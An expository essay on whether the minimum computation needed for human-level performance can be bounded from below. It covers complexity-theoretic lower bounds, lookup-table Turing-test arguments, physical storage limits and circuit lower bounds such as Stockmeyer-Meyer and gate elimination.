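# Whether the minimum computation for human-level task performance can be bounded from below

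## What a lower bound on computation is and what would make one useful

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation tasks need, uses two kinds of bound. An upper bound is an amount known to be enough, because some method does the task with it. A lower bound is an amount proven to be necessary, whatever method is used. For things people do well, such as holding a conversation or recognising a face, upper bounds are fairly easy to find. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Every working AI system also gives an upper bound for the tasks it can do. A lower bound for human-level performance would be much harder to get.

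One working system is enough to prove an upper bound. A lower bound has to hold against every possible method, including methods that nobody has thought of yet. A University of Alaska lecture outline, *Outline for November 17, 2025* (2025), has the point in its shortest form: to call a computation possible is to make a claim about one algorithm, and to call it impossible is to make a claim about all of them. Erickson (2010), in *Lower Bounds*, writes the cost of a problem as

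$$T(n) = \min_{A}\ \max_{|X|=n} T_A(X),$$

where $A$ ranges over the algorithms that solve the problem, $X$ over the inputs of size $n$, and $T_A(X)$ is the time that $A$ takes on $X$. Any single algorithm caps this minimum from above. No single algorithm, and no collection of a thousand, holds it up from below. The best known upper bound, meaning the least computation at which anyone has done the task so far, can therefore only fall.

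Carlsmith compares the situation to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists nearby. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, so the minimum is no higher than that. It doesn't show how much lower the minimum might be, because a brick count doesn't explain how efficient bridges can get.

### A lower bound that works

Some lower bounds are easy to prove. One example is the number of comparisons needed to find the largest of $n$ different numbers in an unordered list, when the only way to learn about them is to compare two at a time. Going down the list and remembering the largest number so far takes $n-1$ comparisons, so $n-1$ is an upper bound on the number needed.

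OpenDSA's *Finding the Maximum Value*, a chapter of an online textbook, proves that finding the largest of $n$ numbers takes at least $n-1$ comparisons by counting losers. Every number except the largest must lose at least once, since a number that has never lost might still be the largest. Each comparison produces at most one new loser, so producing $n-1$ losers takes at least $n-1$ comparisons. Before this proof, the chapter presents a tempting one that fails because it assumes the largest number must beat each of the others directly. In a knockout tournament with 16 players, the champion plays only four of the 15 others.

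Erickson reaches the same figure by imagining an adversary who makes up the numbers as the algorithm compares them. If the algorithm stops early, at least two numbers have not lost a comparison. The adversary can make either of them the largest without contradicting any earlier answer, so he can make whatever the algorithm says wrong. Neither argument depends on the order of the comparisons or how the algorithm chooses them, so each short proof covers infinitely many methods.

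This bound is about as good as lower bounds get, because it is exact, holds at every size and equals the upper bound. A small change to the task is enough to lose these properties. Cremer (2026) constructed a 28-comparison procedure in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons*, after Dörrer and colleagues had ruled out 27 by computer search. For the 8th smallest of 16, the answer is either 28 or 29, and nobody knows which. Cremer's program found the 28-comparison procedure in about five seconds on a desktop processor. In his experiments, proving that a given number of comparisons was too few took far more computation than finding a procedure that used no more than that number.

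### Operations, memory and training

"Computation" can refer to several resources, including work and speed. Work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and speed in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. A job of $10^{15}$ FLOP takes one second on a machine that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and about twelve days on a machine a million times slower. A minimum number of operations therefore implies a minimum speed only if the job must be finished within a given time.

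Carlsmith points out that tasks also need memory and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can move numbers in and out of storage. These can replace some operations. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) observes that, with enough memory, a program can look up answers in a stored table and calculate almost nothing. Parameters, the adjustable numbers that a trained neural network stores, can also replace operations. Even if someone proved that a task needs a trillion parameters, it might still need few operations per answer, since a program could use a small fraction of them each time. Conversely, a network with few parameters can apply them repeatedly, so a lower bound on operations would not imply a comparable lower bound on the size of the network.

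Training and inference also need separate lower bounds. Training computes a model's parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model on a task. Training usually takes far more computation because it involves running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for example, trained on roughly five million games. But a lower bound on training would be little help in estimating the computation needed for a single answer, and anyone who copies a finished model gets its parameters without repeating the training.

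### Four ways in which a bound can miss

Even for one resource, lower bounds differ in what they rule out.

Most results in complexity theory are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the required computation grows as inputs grow without limit. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the standard objection to reading too much into growth rates. An algorithm that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps on an input of size $n$ counts as inefficient because its running time is exponential, while one that takes $n^{10000}$ steps counts as efficient. Yet the inefficient algorithm is faster for every input size from 2 up to about 31 trillion. An asymptotic lower bound can likewise be correct without constraining the computation needed for any input that will ever arise.

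Lower bounds for a specific input size exist, mostly for tiny problems. Sixteen numbers can be in about 21 trillion different orders, and $k$ comparisons can produce at most $2^k$ different patterns of answers, so sorting them takes at least 45 comparisons. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) shows by exhaustive computer search that the true minimum is 46.

A bound may also hold only for the worst input. Suppose someone wants to know whether a road network connects 100 towns, and can ask only whether a direct road joins a given pair. There are 4,950 pairs. An adversary can force the questioner to ask about all of them by answering "no" except where a "no" would prove the network disconnected. If roads are plentiful, 99 well-chosen questions can be enough. Worst and ordinary cases also differ for NP-complete problems, a large family that includes route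 planning and for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of these problems. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory has nothing practical to teach about the limits of AI, since its results concern fully general solutions and limiting behaviour. Most results in the field do fit that description, but the proofs about 16 numbers show that they don't have to.

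Many lower bounds are also conditional, meaning that they hold only if an unproved hypothesis about some other problem is true. One such hypothesis concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and for decades researchers assumed that no method could do substantially better. They used this assumption to derive lower bounds for many other problems, such as finding three points on a common line. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. Nobody has found a similar speedup for finding three points on a line, but researchers have lost their reason for thinking that none exists.

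Later that month, Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, and the hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with $n$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could hold. The refutation therefore removed the premise of every lower bound that rested on the hypothesis, without reducing the computation needed for any real instance. The 3SUM result is less extreme, but for a billion numbers the better exponent saves under 2 percent, even before counting constant factors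 that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

The bound for finding the largest number is unconditional, but unconditional bounds are rare for problems that look hard. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an important one on 23 November 2026, about a function of matrices called the permanent. The field's central question, whether NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms (P versus NP), remains open, though it is reasonable to bet that they don't. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they don't at 96 percent, having earlier lowered it from 97 to 95 after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved.

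The last distinction is between a bound on a task and a bound on only one method of doing it. Erickson stresses that "all algorithms" has no formal definition, so every proof must first specify a model of computation, which lists the operations an algorithm may use. The proof about the largest number allows only comparisons between two entries. If any yes-or-no question were allowed, such as whether the largest number is in an odd position, 20 questions would be enough for a list of a million, where comparisons would take 999,999. Erickson says that this change is unrealistic, but others are practical. For example, searching a sorted list with yes-or-no questions takes a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, while hashing, which computes from an item the place where it should be stored, takes a constant number of steps on average, however long the list.

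Researchers had proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that 3SUM takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for any procedure that only tests the signs of weighted sums of three inputs at a time. The new algorithm doesn't contradict that theorem, because it turns the question into one about triangles in a network and counts them by multiplying matrices. Allowing tests on six inputs had already cut the number of tests to roughly $n \log^2 n$, well before anyone had an algorithm whose total running time was substantially below $n^2$. A lower bound for one neural network design could likewise be avoided by a system that works differently.

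### What a forecaster would need

A forecaster could use a lower bound to show that an AI capability cannot arrive before a certain date, and a regulator could use one to exempt computers too small to be dangerous. For either purpose, the bound would need to give a number of operations for a task of fixed size, apply to all methods, and be within a few orders of magnitude of what systems use now. A growth rate alone doesn't give that number, and a bound on one method doesn't rule out a new method that needs fewer operations. The regulator would also have to specify whether the bound counts operations in training or in inference.

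Closeness to present use matters because true but useless bounds are always available. A program that must read a whole page of text to answer questions about it has to look at some 3,000 characters, so it needs at least 3,000 steps. The chip in a washing machine can perform that many in a fraction of a second. One minute of computation at Carlsmith's figure for the brain is $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, about thirteen orders of magnitude more. Proofs of stronger bounds are rare even for well-defined problems. The chapter *Analysing problems* in a data structures textbook describes sorting as one of relatively few cases where anyone has proved a higher bound than the size of the input and output implies.

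Human-level performance is not a well-defined problem in that sense. A proof needs a function, or at least a rule that fixes which outputs are correct for each input, and it's hard to write one down for human-level performance. Growth rates need inputs of every length, while human conversations are finite. Aaronson raised this problem in 2011 about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Because the test refers to human beings, it may have no natural version for arbitrary lengths. People are also the standard of correctness, and they vary. *10 quick takes about AGI* describes human intelligence as covering a wide range even in absolute terms. Carlsmith could not see how to bound the number of object categories a person can recognise.

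People make errors, so a machine at human level may make them too, and allowing a small error rate can greatly reduce the computation a task needs. An algorithm needs at least 500,000 comparisons to find a number that is certain to be in the upper half of a list of a million numbers, because it has to establish that half the list is smaller. If it instead picks ten numbers at random and keeps the largest, it needs only nine comparisons and fails less than once in a thousand tries.

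## A lookup table that passes the Turing test

In a Turing test, the machine and a human judge exchange typed messages for a limited time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though huge. A machine could store a sensible reply for every point in every conversation and pass by looking replies up. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy noticed this in 1956. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes their remark that a machine with a suitable dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the usual meaning of the word.

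*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 philosophy paper by Block, describes the machine in detail. Programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour and keep the strings in which one party always makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence. After the judge's next message, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. A smaller version stores a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might type and one reply after each branch. The replies could be those a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

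Block wanted to show that intelligent behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, and he said his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". The machine is relevant to a lower bound on computation because it does so little for each reply.

### Three thousand steps

The size of the table depends on how much information a conversation carries. In 2025 the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed human behaviour from typing to memory tasks. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they found that information affecting the outcome flows at about 10 bits per second. The rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person resolves each second, given a task and a set of possible actions. A typist's choice of key counts, for example, because pressing a different key changes the outcome.

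At 10 bits per second, a five-minute conversation carries about 3,000 bits, enough to distinguish $2^{3000}$ (about $10^{903}$) conversations, and the table needs an entry for each. The machine finds the right entry by following the tree, with one yes-or-no branch per bit. This takes about 3,000 steps for the whole conversation, hardly more work than reading the messages. At Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second, a brain performs $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations in the same five minutes, a hundred trillion times as many.

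The 10-bit figure is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 39 bits per second for speech, measured across 17 languages. At that rate the table grows to about $10^{3522}$ entries, but the number of steps only quadruples. Other ways of counting conversations show the same pattern. For an hour-long test, Block considered an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings, based on 100 sentences with $10^{15}$ meaningful choices for each. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed messages of up to 500 characters, built mostly from 10,000 common words, and got about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes. These estimates differ by 16,000 orders of magnitude, but finding one entry takes about 5,000 branchings in the smaller table and 58,000 in the larger.

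Block argued that a lookup table could also control a robot that sees and hears, because its senses have finite resolution and so can deliver only finitely many inputs in a given time. Zheng and Meister estimate total sensory input at about $10^9$ bits per second. Using a table that covers five minutes of this input would take about $3 \times 10^{11}$ steps, still a million times fewer than the brain estimate.

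So for any task of fixed length, the number of operations alone has almost no lower bound beyond what it takes to read the input and write the answer. A useful bound must also account for size. Circuit size does this, because a network of gates has to contain the table it uses. The length of the program's text would not work as well, since a short program could generate the whole table before the judge arrived. McDermott similarly points out that if someone had a working computer model of a mind, automatic rewriting rules could in principle turn it into the table. Filling in $10^{903}$ entries would take at least $10^{903}$ operations, but as with training, these would happen before the first question, so a bound on inference alone would not count them.

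### Can physics exclude the table?

The obvious objection is that no such table could exist. Shieber made the objection precise using interactive proofs, a computer science method in which a questioner tests a claim by asking random questions and accepts a small chance of error.

His argument begins with what a judge can learn from a sample. If three-quarters of the darts thrown at random at a board land on red, much of the board is probably red. Similarly, a machine that could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible tests has a probability of less than $e^{-k/16}$ of doing so in at least three-quarters of $k$ randomly chosen ones. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A judge who has held a modest number of conversations can therefore be confident that the machine could also have handled a large share of the others. If it works by memorising, it must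 have stored replies for those too, and the number of stored replies it needs doubles with every extra bit of conversation.

Shieber then estimated how much information the universe could store. Allowing one bit for every cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across, the scale below which physicists expect space to stop holding information, he got $10^{184}$ bits and rounded up to $10^{200}$. A table would exceed that capacity at roughly 670 bits of conversation, which at one bit per character is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, 800 words of conversation would be enough to rule out a lookup table.

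*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refines the limit to 36.6 seconds, then accounts for the speed of light. A reply stored too far away can't reach the judge before the test ends, and the space within reach holds only enough replies for 27 seconds. This limit no longer depends on the size of the universe. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would hold enough replies for less than six seconds of conversation. Shieber assumed that speech carries almost 17 bits per second. At Zheng and Meister's lower rate, the 36.6-second limit rises to about a minute, so the five-minute table is still impossible.

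Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too big, and replied that it only needed to be logically possible. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would leave room for any number of tapes. Shieber answers that under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. Logical possibility may be enough for a dispute about the meaning of "intelligence", but a forecaster cares about machines that someone could build, and Shieber's argument rules out building the table.

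Shieber's argument excludes little else, however. It applies to machines that store a separate reply for every conversation, and it sets no minimum on the operations or storage of a machine that reuses anything from one conversation in another. It rules out neither a program with $10^9$ bits of storage nor one with $10^{30}$.

### Between the table and the pamphlet

In the 2009 computer science paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque shows what lies in between for a much simpler task. He was answering John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. In Levesque's version, the Summation Room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum.

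Book A stores the sum of every possible list of twenty ten-digit numbers. It needs $10^{200}$ entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$. Book B is a pamphlet containing the sums of all pairs of single digits, with instructions for adding column by column and carrying. Each of the ten columns has twenty digits, and adding each digit takes three lookups, so the whole sum takes 600. Book D has a larger table than Book B, with instructions for adding two columns at a time. Book C stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, with instructions for going down the list and adding one number at a time.

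| Book | Stored entries | Lookups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{200}$ | 1 |
| C | $10^{20}$ | 20, plus some for carries |
| D | 10,000 | 300 |
| B | 100 | 600 |

All four books give the same answers, so the number of lookups addition needs depends on how much storage the adder has. The amount of extra storage needed to reduce the lookups varies greatly. Moving from B to D halves the lookups and takes 100 times as many entries. Book C, which Levesque placed at the limit of what anyone could then build, reduces the lookups by at most a factor of 30 compared with the pamphlet. Reducing them by the remaining factor of 20 would take 10^180 times as much storage.

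Nobody knows whether conversation behaves like this. If it does, a limit on storage would also imply a fairly high minimum number of operations. Levesque argues that conversation must be harder to fake than addition, but he concedes that "we can only wave our hands" about the book for Chinese. We can compare the four arithmetic books because we know how to add, but we have no comparable account of which parts of a conversation a program could store and which it would have to work out.

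Conversation may also suit partial tables better than arithmetic does. Levesque points out that a book covering $10^{20}$ of the possible lists would contain a random list with probability only $10^{-180}$. But people don't choose their remarks at random, and many openings and questions recur. The chatbot A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, in 2000, 2001 and 2004. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes a description of it as little more than a very long list of canned answers. The contest was a weak test, and McDermott notes that interviews usually lasted five minutes and that the organisers asked judges not to probe too sharply. Still, A.L.I.C.E. shows that the storage a table needs depends heavily on how hard the judge tries.

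Block suggested several ways to shrink his machine. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine could also be as inattentive as a bored person, or combine a few trees with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. McDermott objects that such savings soon begin to turn the table into an ordinary program. If the judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine to recall it, the pure table needs a separate subtree for every name the judge might have given. A machine that can save the name in a labelled slot needs only one subtree, but it is no longer a pure table. McDermott therefore insists that anyone who appeals to the table must keep it exhaustive.

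That is a fair rule in an argument about whether a trivial machine could pass. But a proof of a lower bound can't rely on it, because the bound has to hold for every mixture of storage and calculation, including mixtures that nobody would call a table.

### What nobody can prove about the compact program

Aaronson used the table to argue that anyone who says a computer can't pass the Turing test must be making a claim about resources. He allowed a conversation of $10^{20}$ bits, far more than two people would ever exchange before judging each other conscious. A table covering every such conversation would still be finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense. This is a problem for Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can do something no computer can, because Penrose relied on limits to what is computable at all.

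According to Aaronson, Penrose could have claimed that any program that passes the test must use time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which would make the giant table essentially the best anyone can do. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this claim, and it is false if the brain, with about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses, is in effect an efficient classical computer. Even if the claim were true, he saw little hope of proving it, since mathematicians can't yet prove much better-defined statements such as P ≠ NP. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him a variant in which a compact program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. That would move the exponential computation from running the program to searching for it.

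Without a proof, the true minimum size could lie anywhere in an enormous range, and Alan Turing's guess was near the bottom of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his 1950 prediction that in about fifty years, computers with about $10^9$ bits of storage would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote him as saying in the same paper that he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than $10^9$ bits, "at any rate against a blind man", and that a store of $10^7$ bits was practicable with the techniques of 1950. He knew of estimates of the brain's storage capacity from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits and favoured the low end. He believed that only a small fraction of that capacity was used for the higher kinds of thinking,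 and that visual impressions probably took up most of the rest.

A store of $10^9$ bits is 125 megabytes. The table for a test of the same length has $10^{903}$ entries, so Turing was guessing that a program could shrink it by nearly 900 orders of magnitude. He was estimating how much storage would be enough, and he gave no argument that less would fail. Trazzi and Yampolskiy nevertheless draw on his figure when they propose limiting the storage of advanced AI systems. They consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, partly because a system with that much could carry a copy of Wikipedia. To guarantee safety through such a limit alone, someone would have to show that no dangerous system fits below it. Turing's guess, if correct, suggests that one might, since 10 gigabytes is 80 times the storage he thought sufficient to pass for a person.

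## Functions proved to need large circuits

A circuit is a fixed network of gates. Each gate takes two bits, from the circuit's inputs or from earlier gates, and produces one bit by one of 16 possible rules, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The size of a circuit is its number of gates. A lookup table cannot get around a lower bound on circuit size, which also limits ordinary programs. In 1979 Pippenger and Fischer showed how to turn a program that takes $T$ steps into a circuit with on the order of $T \log T$ gates, so a task that needs an enormous circuit also needs either a long running time or a very large program.

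Complexity theorists have proved enormous lower bounds on circuit size, but only for functions that no person could compute. Their bounds for functions that are easy to compute are tiny.

### Almost every function is hard

In 1949 Shannon showed that hard functions exist by comparing two numbers, the number of functions and the number of small circuits.

A yes-or-no function of $n$ bits assigns one of two answers to each of the $2^n$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. With three bits there are 256. To describe a circuit with $s$ gates, one chooses a rule and two sources for each gate. There are 16 rules, and each source is one of the $n$ inputs or $s$ gates, so the number of circuits is at most

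$$\left(16\,(n+s)^2\right)^s.$$

Each circuit computes only one function. If the functions outnumber the circuits, some functions have no circuit of that size.

With 100 input bits, there are about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ inputs and therefore $2^{1.27 \times 10^{30}}$ functions. Each gate in a circuit of $10^{27}$ gates takes about 183 bits to describe, 4 for its rule and about 90 for each of its two sources, so there are at most $2^{1.83 \times 10^{29}}$ such circuits. They compute fewer than one in $2^{10^{30}}$ of the functions. A more careful count, which accounts for renumbering the gates not changing the circuit, gives the usual result that almost all functions of $n$ bits need about $2^n/n$ gates, or $1.27 \times 10^{28}$ for 100 bits. A machine that evaluated $10^{15}$ gates per second would take about 400,000 years to produce one answer with a circuit of that size.

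According to *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018), the probability that a randomly chosen function needs on the order of $2^n/n$ gates approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Lupanov proved in 1958 that about $2^n/n$ gates are also enough for any function, so a typical function is nearly as hard as the hardest one.

Shannon's argument doesn't identify any of these functions. If 300 people are in a hall with 200 chairs, at least 100 have no chair, but the arithmetic doesn't show who they are. Flipping a coin to set the output for each of the $2^{100}$ inputs would almost certainly produce a hard function, but it wouldn't prove that the function was hard. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) describes finding specific functions with high circuit complexity as a major open problem.

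If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is anywhere near right, any yes-or-no question about 100 bits that a person can answer within a minute belongs to the tiny fraction of functions that need far fewer gates than most. By his estimate, a brain performs $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations in a minute. Even at 10,000 gates per operation, a circuit could do the same work with $6 \times 10^{20}$ gates, about 20 million times fewer than a typical function of 100 bits needs.

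### A circuit larger than the universe

One way to specify a hard function is to list all functions of $n$ bits in a fixed order and take the first that no circuit of a certain size computes. This description fits exactly one function, but finding its values seems to require searching through all circuits of that size.

Ehrenfeucht used this idea in 1967 to prove a lower bound for a problem in logic. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* (2002), used it to derive a numerical bound. Their proof first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis.

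Stockmeyer and Meyer studied the problem of deciding whether formulas in a certain logical language are true. The formulas are about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, such as "every finite set that contains 5 has a largest member". A procedure that always gives the right answer has existed since around 1960. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit that decides all formulas of up to 610 symbols has more than $10^{125}$ gates. The known universe has room for at most $10^{125}$ protons, even packed tightly together. A formula of 610 symbols takes only 3,660 bits, because the language has 63 symbols and six bits are enough for each.

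Allowing mistakes hardly changes the result. A circuit that can use random bits and only has to be right with probability two-thirds on each formula still needs more than $10^{125}$ gates for formulas of up to 614 symbols.

The proof begins with Shannon's counting argument. There are more functions of 430 bits than circuits with $2^{420}$ gates, so some of these functions have no circuit that small. Let $f$ be the first such function in a fixed order.

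Next, for each 430-bit input $x$, Stockmeyer and Meyer wrote a formula that is true exactly when $f$ answers "yes" on $x$. It means that there is a function that no circuit with $2^{420}$ gates computes, every earlier function has such a circuit, and this function answers "yes" on $x$. They could write this in the language because a finite set of numbers can encode a function, a circuit or the record of a computation. They also needed the formula to be short, and got it down to 610 symbols, 133 of which specify $x$.

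Suppose that a circuit with $10^{125}$ gates could decide all formulas of up to 610 symbols. A second circuit, with at most about $2 \times 10^{11}$ gates, can turn $x$ into the corresponding formula. Joined together, the two circuits would compute $f$ with fewer gates than $f$ needs, so the first circuit can't exist.

Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to the Berry paradox, in which "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" is itself an eighteen-syllable name for that integer.

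The proof depends on the language being able to describe all circuits of a given size and make statements about them. Stockmeyer and Meyer say the method works more generally for problems that can encode any exponential-time computation. They doubted that even the NP-complete problems can do this, and human skills seem still less likely to. Nobody knows how to turn a question about all circuits with $2^{420}$ gates into a photograph of a face, so that recognising the face would answer the question. A judge in a Turing test could type in one of the 610-symbol formulas, but most people would reply that they didn't know whether it was true, and a machine could pass by giving the same reply.

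The bound also concerns only the hardest formulas. If a circuit gets some formulas wrong, adding a table of the right answers corrects it and uses about 3,660 gates per formula. So any circuit with fewer than $10^{124}$ gates must get more than $10^{121}$ formulas wrong. But there are about $10^{1097}$ strings of 610 symbols, and Stockmeyer and Meyer call $10^{121}$ an insignificant fraction of the formulas of that length. They could not show that even a fixed percentage of the formulas had to be hard.

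### Functions that are easy to compute

A lower bound relevant to human skills would have to apply to functions that circuits of a reasonable size can compute, and the known bounds for these functions are far weaker.

Any function that depends on all $n$ of its input bits needs at least $n-1$ gates, because each gate combines only two signals into one. In 1965 Kloss and Malyshev proved a bound of about $2n$ for a specific function. Stockmeyer raised the bound to $2.5n$ in 1977, and Blum raised it to $3n$ in 1984. More than thirty years later, Find and colleagues improved it to $(3+\frac{1}{86})n$. *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (Li and Yang, 2021) raised it to $3.1n$, minus a term that becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows. For a million input bits, enough for a black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, $3.1n$ is 3.1 million gates, while a typical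 function needs about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}/1{,}000{,}000$ gates.

These results use a method called gate elimination. The simplest example is parity, the function that outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd and 0 otherwise. In any circuit for parity, fixing one input bit at 0 makes each gate that receives it either constant or dependent only on its other input, so one can remove those gates and rewire the rest. The remaining circuit computes the parity of the other $n-1$ bits. Repeating this until one bit is left takes $n-1$ steps, each of which removes at least one gate, so the original circuit had at least $n-1$ gates.

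Proving a higher bound requires removing more gates at each step while the function stays non-constant for nearly $n$ steps. Li and Yang used affine dispersers, functions that stay non-constant even when one repeatedly replaces an input with the parity of some of the others. Removing three gates per step gives a bound of $3n$. To raise it to $3.1n$, they had to examine many possible arrangements of neighbouring gates and keep track of those that prevent removing more gates.

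Li and Yang thought it seemed hopeless to prove a bound that grows faster than $n$ by gate elimination, because the method uses only small neighbourhoods of the circuit. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) cites a proof that one formal version of gate elimination can't prove a bound above $5n$. The record was still $3.1n$ in April 2026.

In 1982 Kannan proved that, for any fixed power of $n$, some problem needs circuits whose size grows faster than that power. But these problems belong to a class that is probably harder than NP, and nobody knows how to solve them efficiently.

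### Checking a list for repeats

In November 2026, an OpenAI paper about the number of steps needed to multiply matrices gave the first lower bound that grows faster than linearly for an easily computed function. The function is element distinctness, which determines whether all the items in a list are different. Computers can compute it quickly by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring items.

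In its paper, OpenAI proved a bound for a special kind of network as a step towards the main result. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not draw attention to this step, and that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed its importance for ordinary circuits while reading the paper. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the translation from one kind of network to the other.

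The exact statement is about lists of $2^w$ items with $2w$ bits each. Let $N = 2^w \cdot 2w$ be the total number of input bits. Then for some number $\eta > 0$ and all sufficiently large $w$, any circuit that decides whether the items are all different has more than

$$\frac{N w^{\eta} - 3N}{4}$$

gates. Since $w$ is roughly the logarithm of $N$, the bound grows as $N$ times a power of $\log N$. It therefore overtakes $3.1N$, $5N$ and any other fixed multiple of $N$ eventually.

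When it does so depends on $\eta$, whose value nobody knows. OpenAI's proof shows by contradiction that a suitable $\eta$ exists, but doesn't give a way to calculate it. For a list of about a million items, $w = 20$. If $\eta$ is below about 0.37, $20^{\eta}$ is less than 3 and the formula gives a negative number of gates. If $\eta$ were 0.01, the formula would stay negative until $w$ reached $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, and the list would then have $2^w$ items. Knowing $\eta$ would not be enough, because the proof doesn't specify how large "sufficiently large" is. The theorem ends half a century of linear bounds, but it doesn't give a minimum number of gates for a list of any particular length.

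### Why most methods fail

Researchers had proved exponential lower bounds for several restricted kinds of circuit, but progress on general circuits was slow. In the 1990s Razborov and Rudich found a reason for this when they showed that the methods behind many of those proofs probably can't work for general circuits.

One of the restricted kinds has a fixed number of layers, with gates that can take any number of inputs. Fixing most of the input bits at random usually simplifies a small circuit of this kind until it depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Parity still depends on every remaining bit, so no small circuit of this kind can compute it.

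The proof relies on resistance to simplification, a property that parity has and functions with small circuits of this kind lack. Razborov and Rudich noted that a large share of all functions have such properties, and that a computer can test for them fairly quickly when given a function's complete table of answers. They called proofs based on such properties natural proofs.

The obstacle comes from cryptography. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, but no efficient test can distinguish them from functions chosen at random. Suppose someone found a natural proof of a strong lower bound for general circuits. Random functions would often have the property used in the proof, while pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits, would never have it. Testing for the property would therefore distinguish the two. So if pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no such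 proof is possible.

*The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and Tight Barriers* (Fan, Li and Yang, 2021) showed that pseudorandom functions, if they exist, can be built with about $2n$ gates. The difficulty of proving lower bounds therefore begins with very small circuits, well below the sizes that matter for P versus NP.

Proofs that are not natural remain possible. The Stockmeyer-Meyer proof uses diagonalization, an old kind of argument that constructs one function to differ from everything small circuits compute, so it doesn't need a property that many functions share. But on its own, diagonalization had worked only for problems that can describe computations, such as those expressed in Stockmeyer and Meyer's logical language.

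### The permanent

The November 2026 proofs about the permanent use diagonalization again. For a two-by-two matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger matrices, both functions still add up products of one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 matrix has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products.

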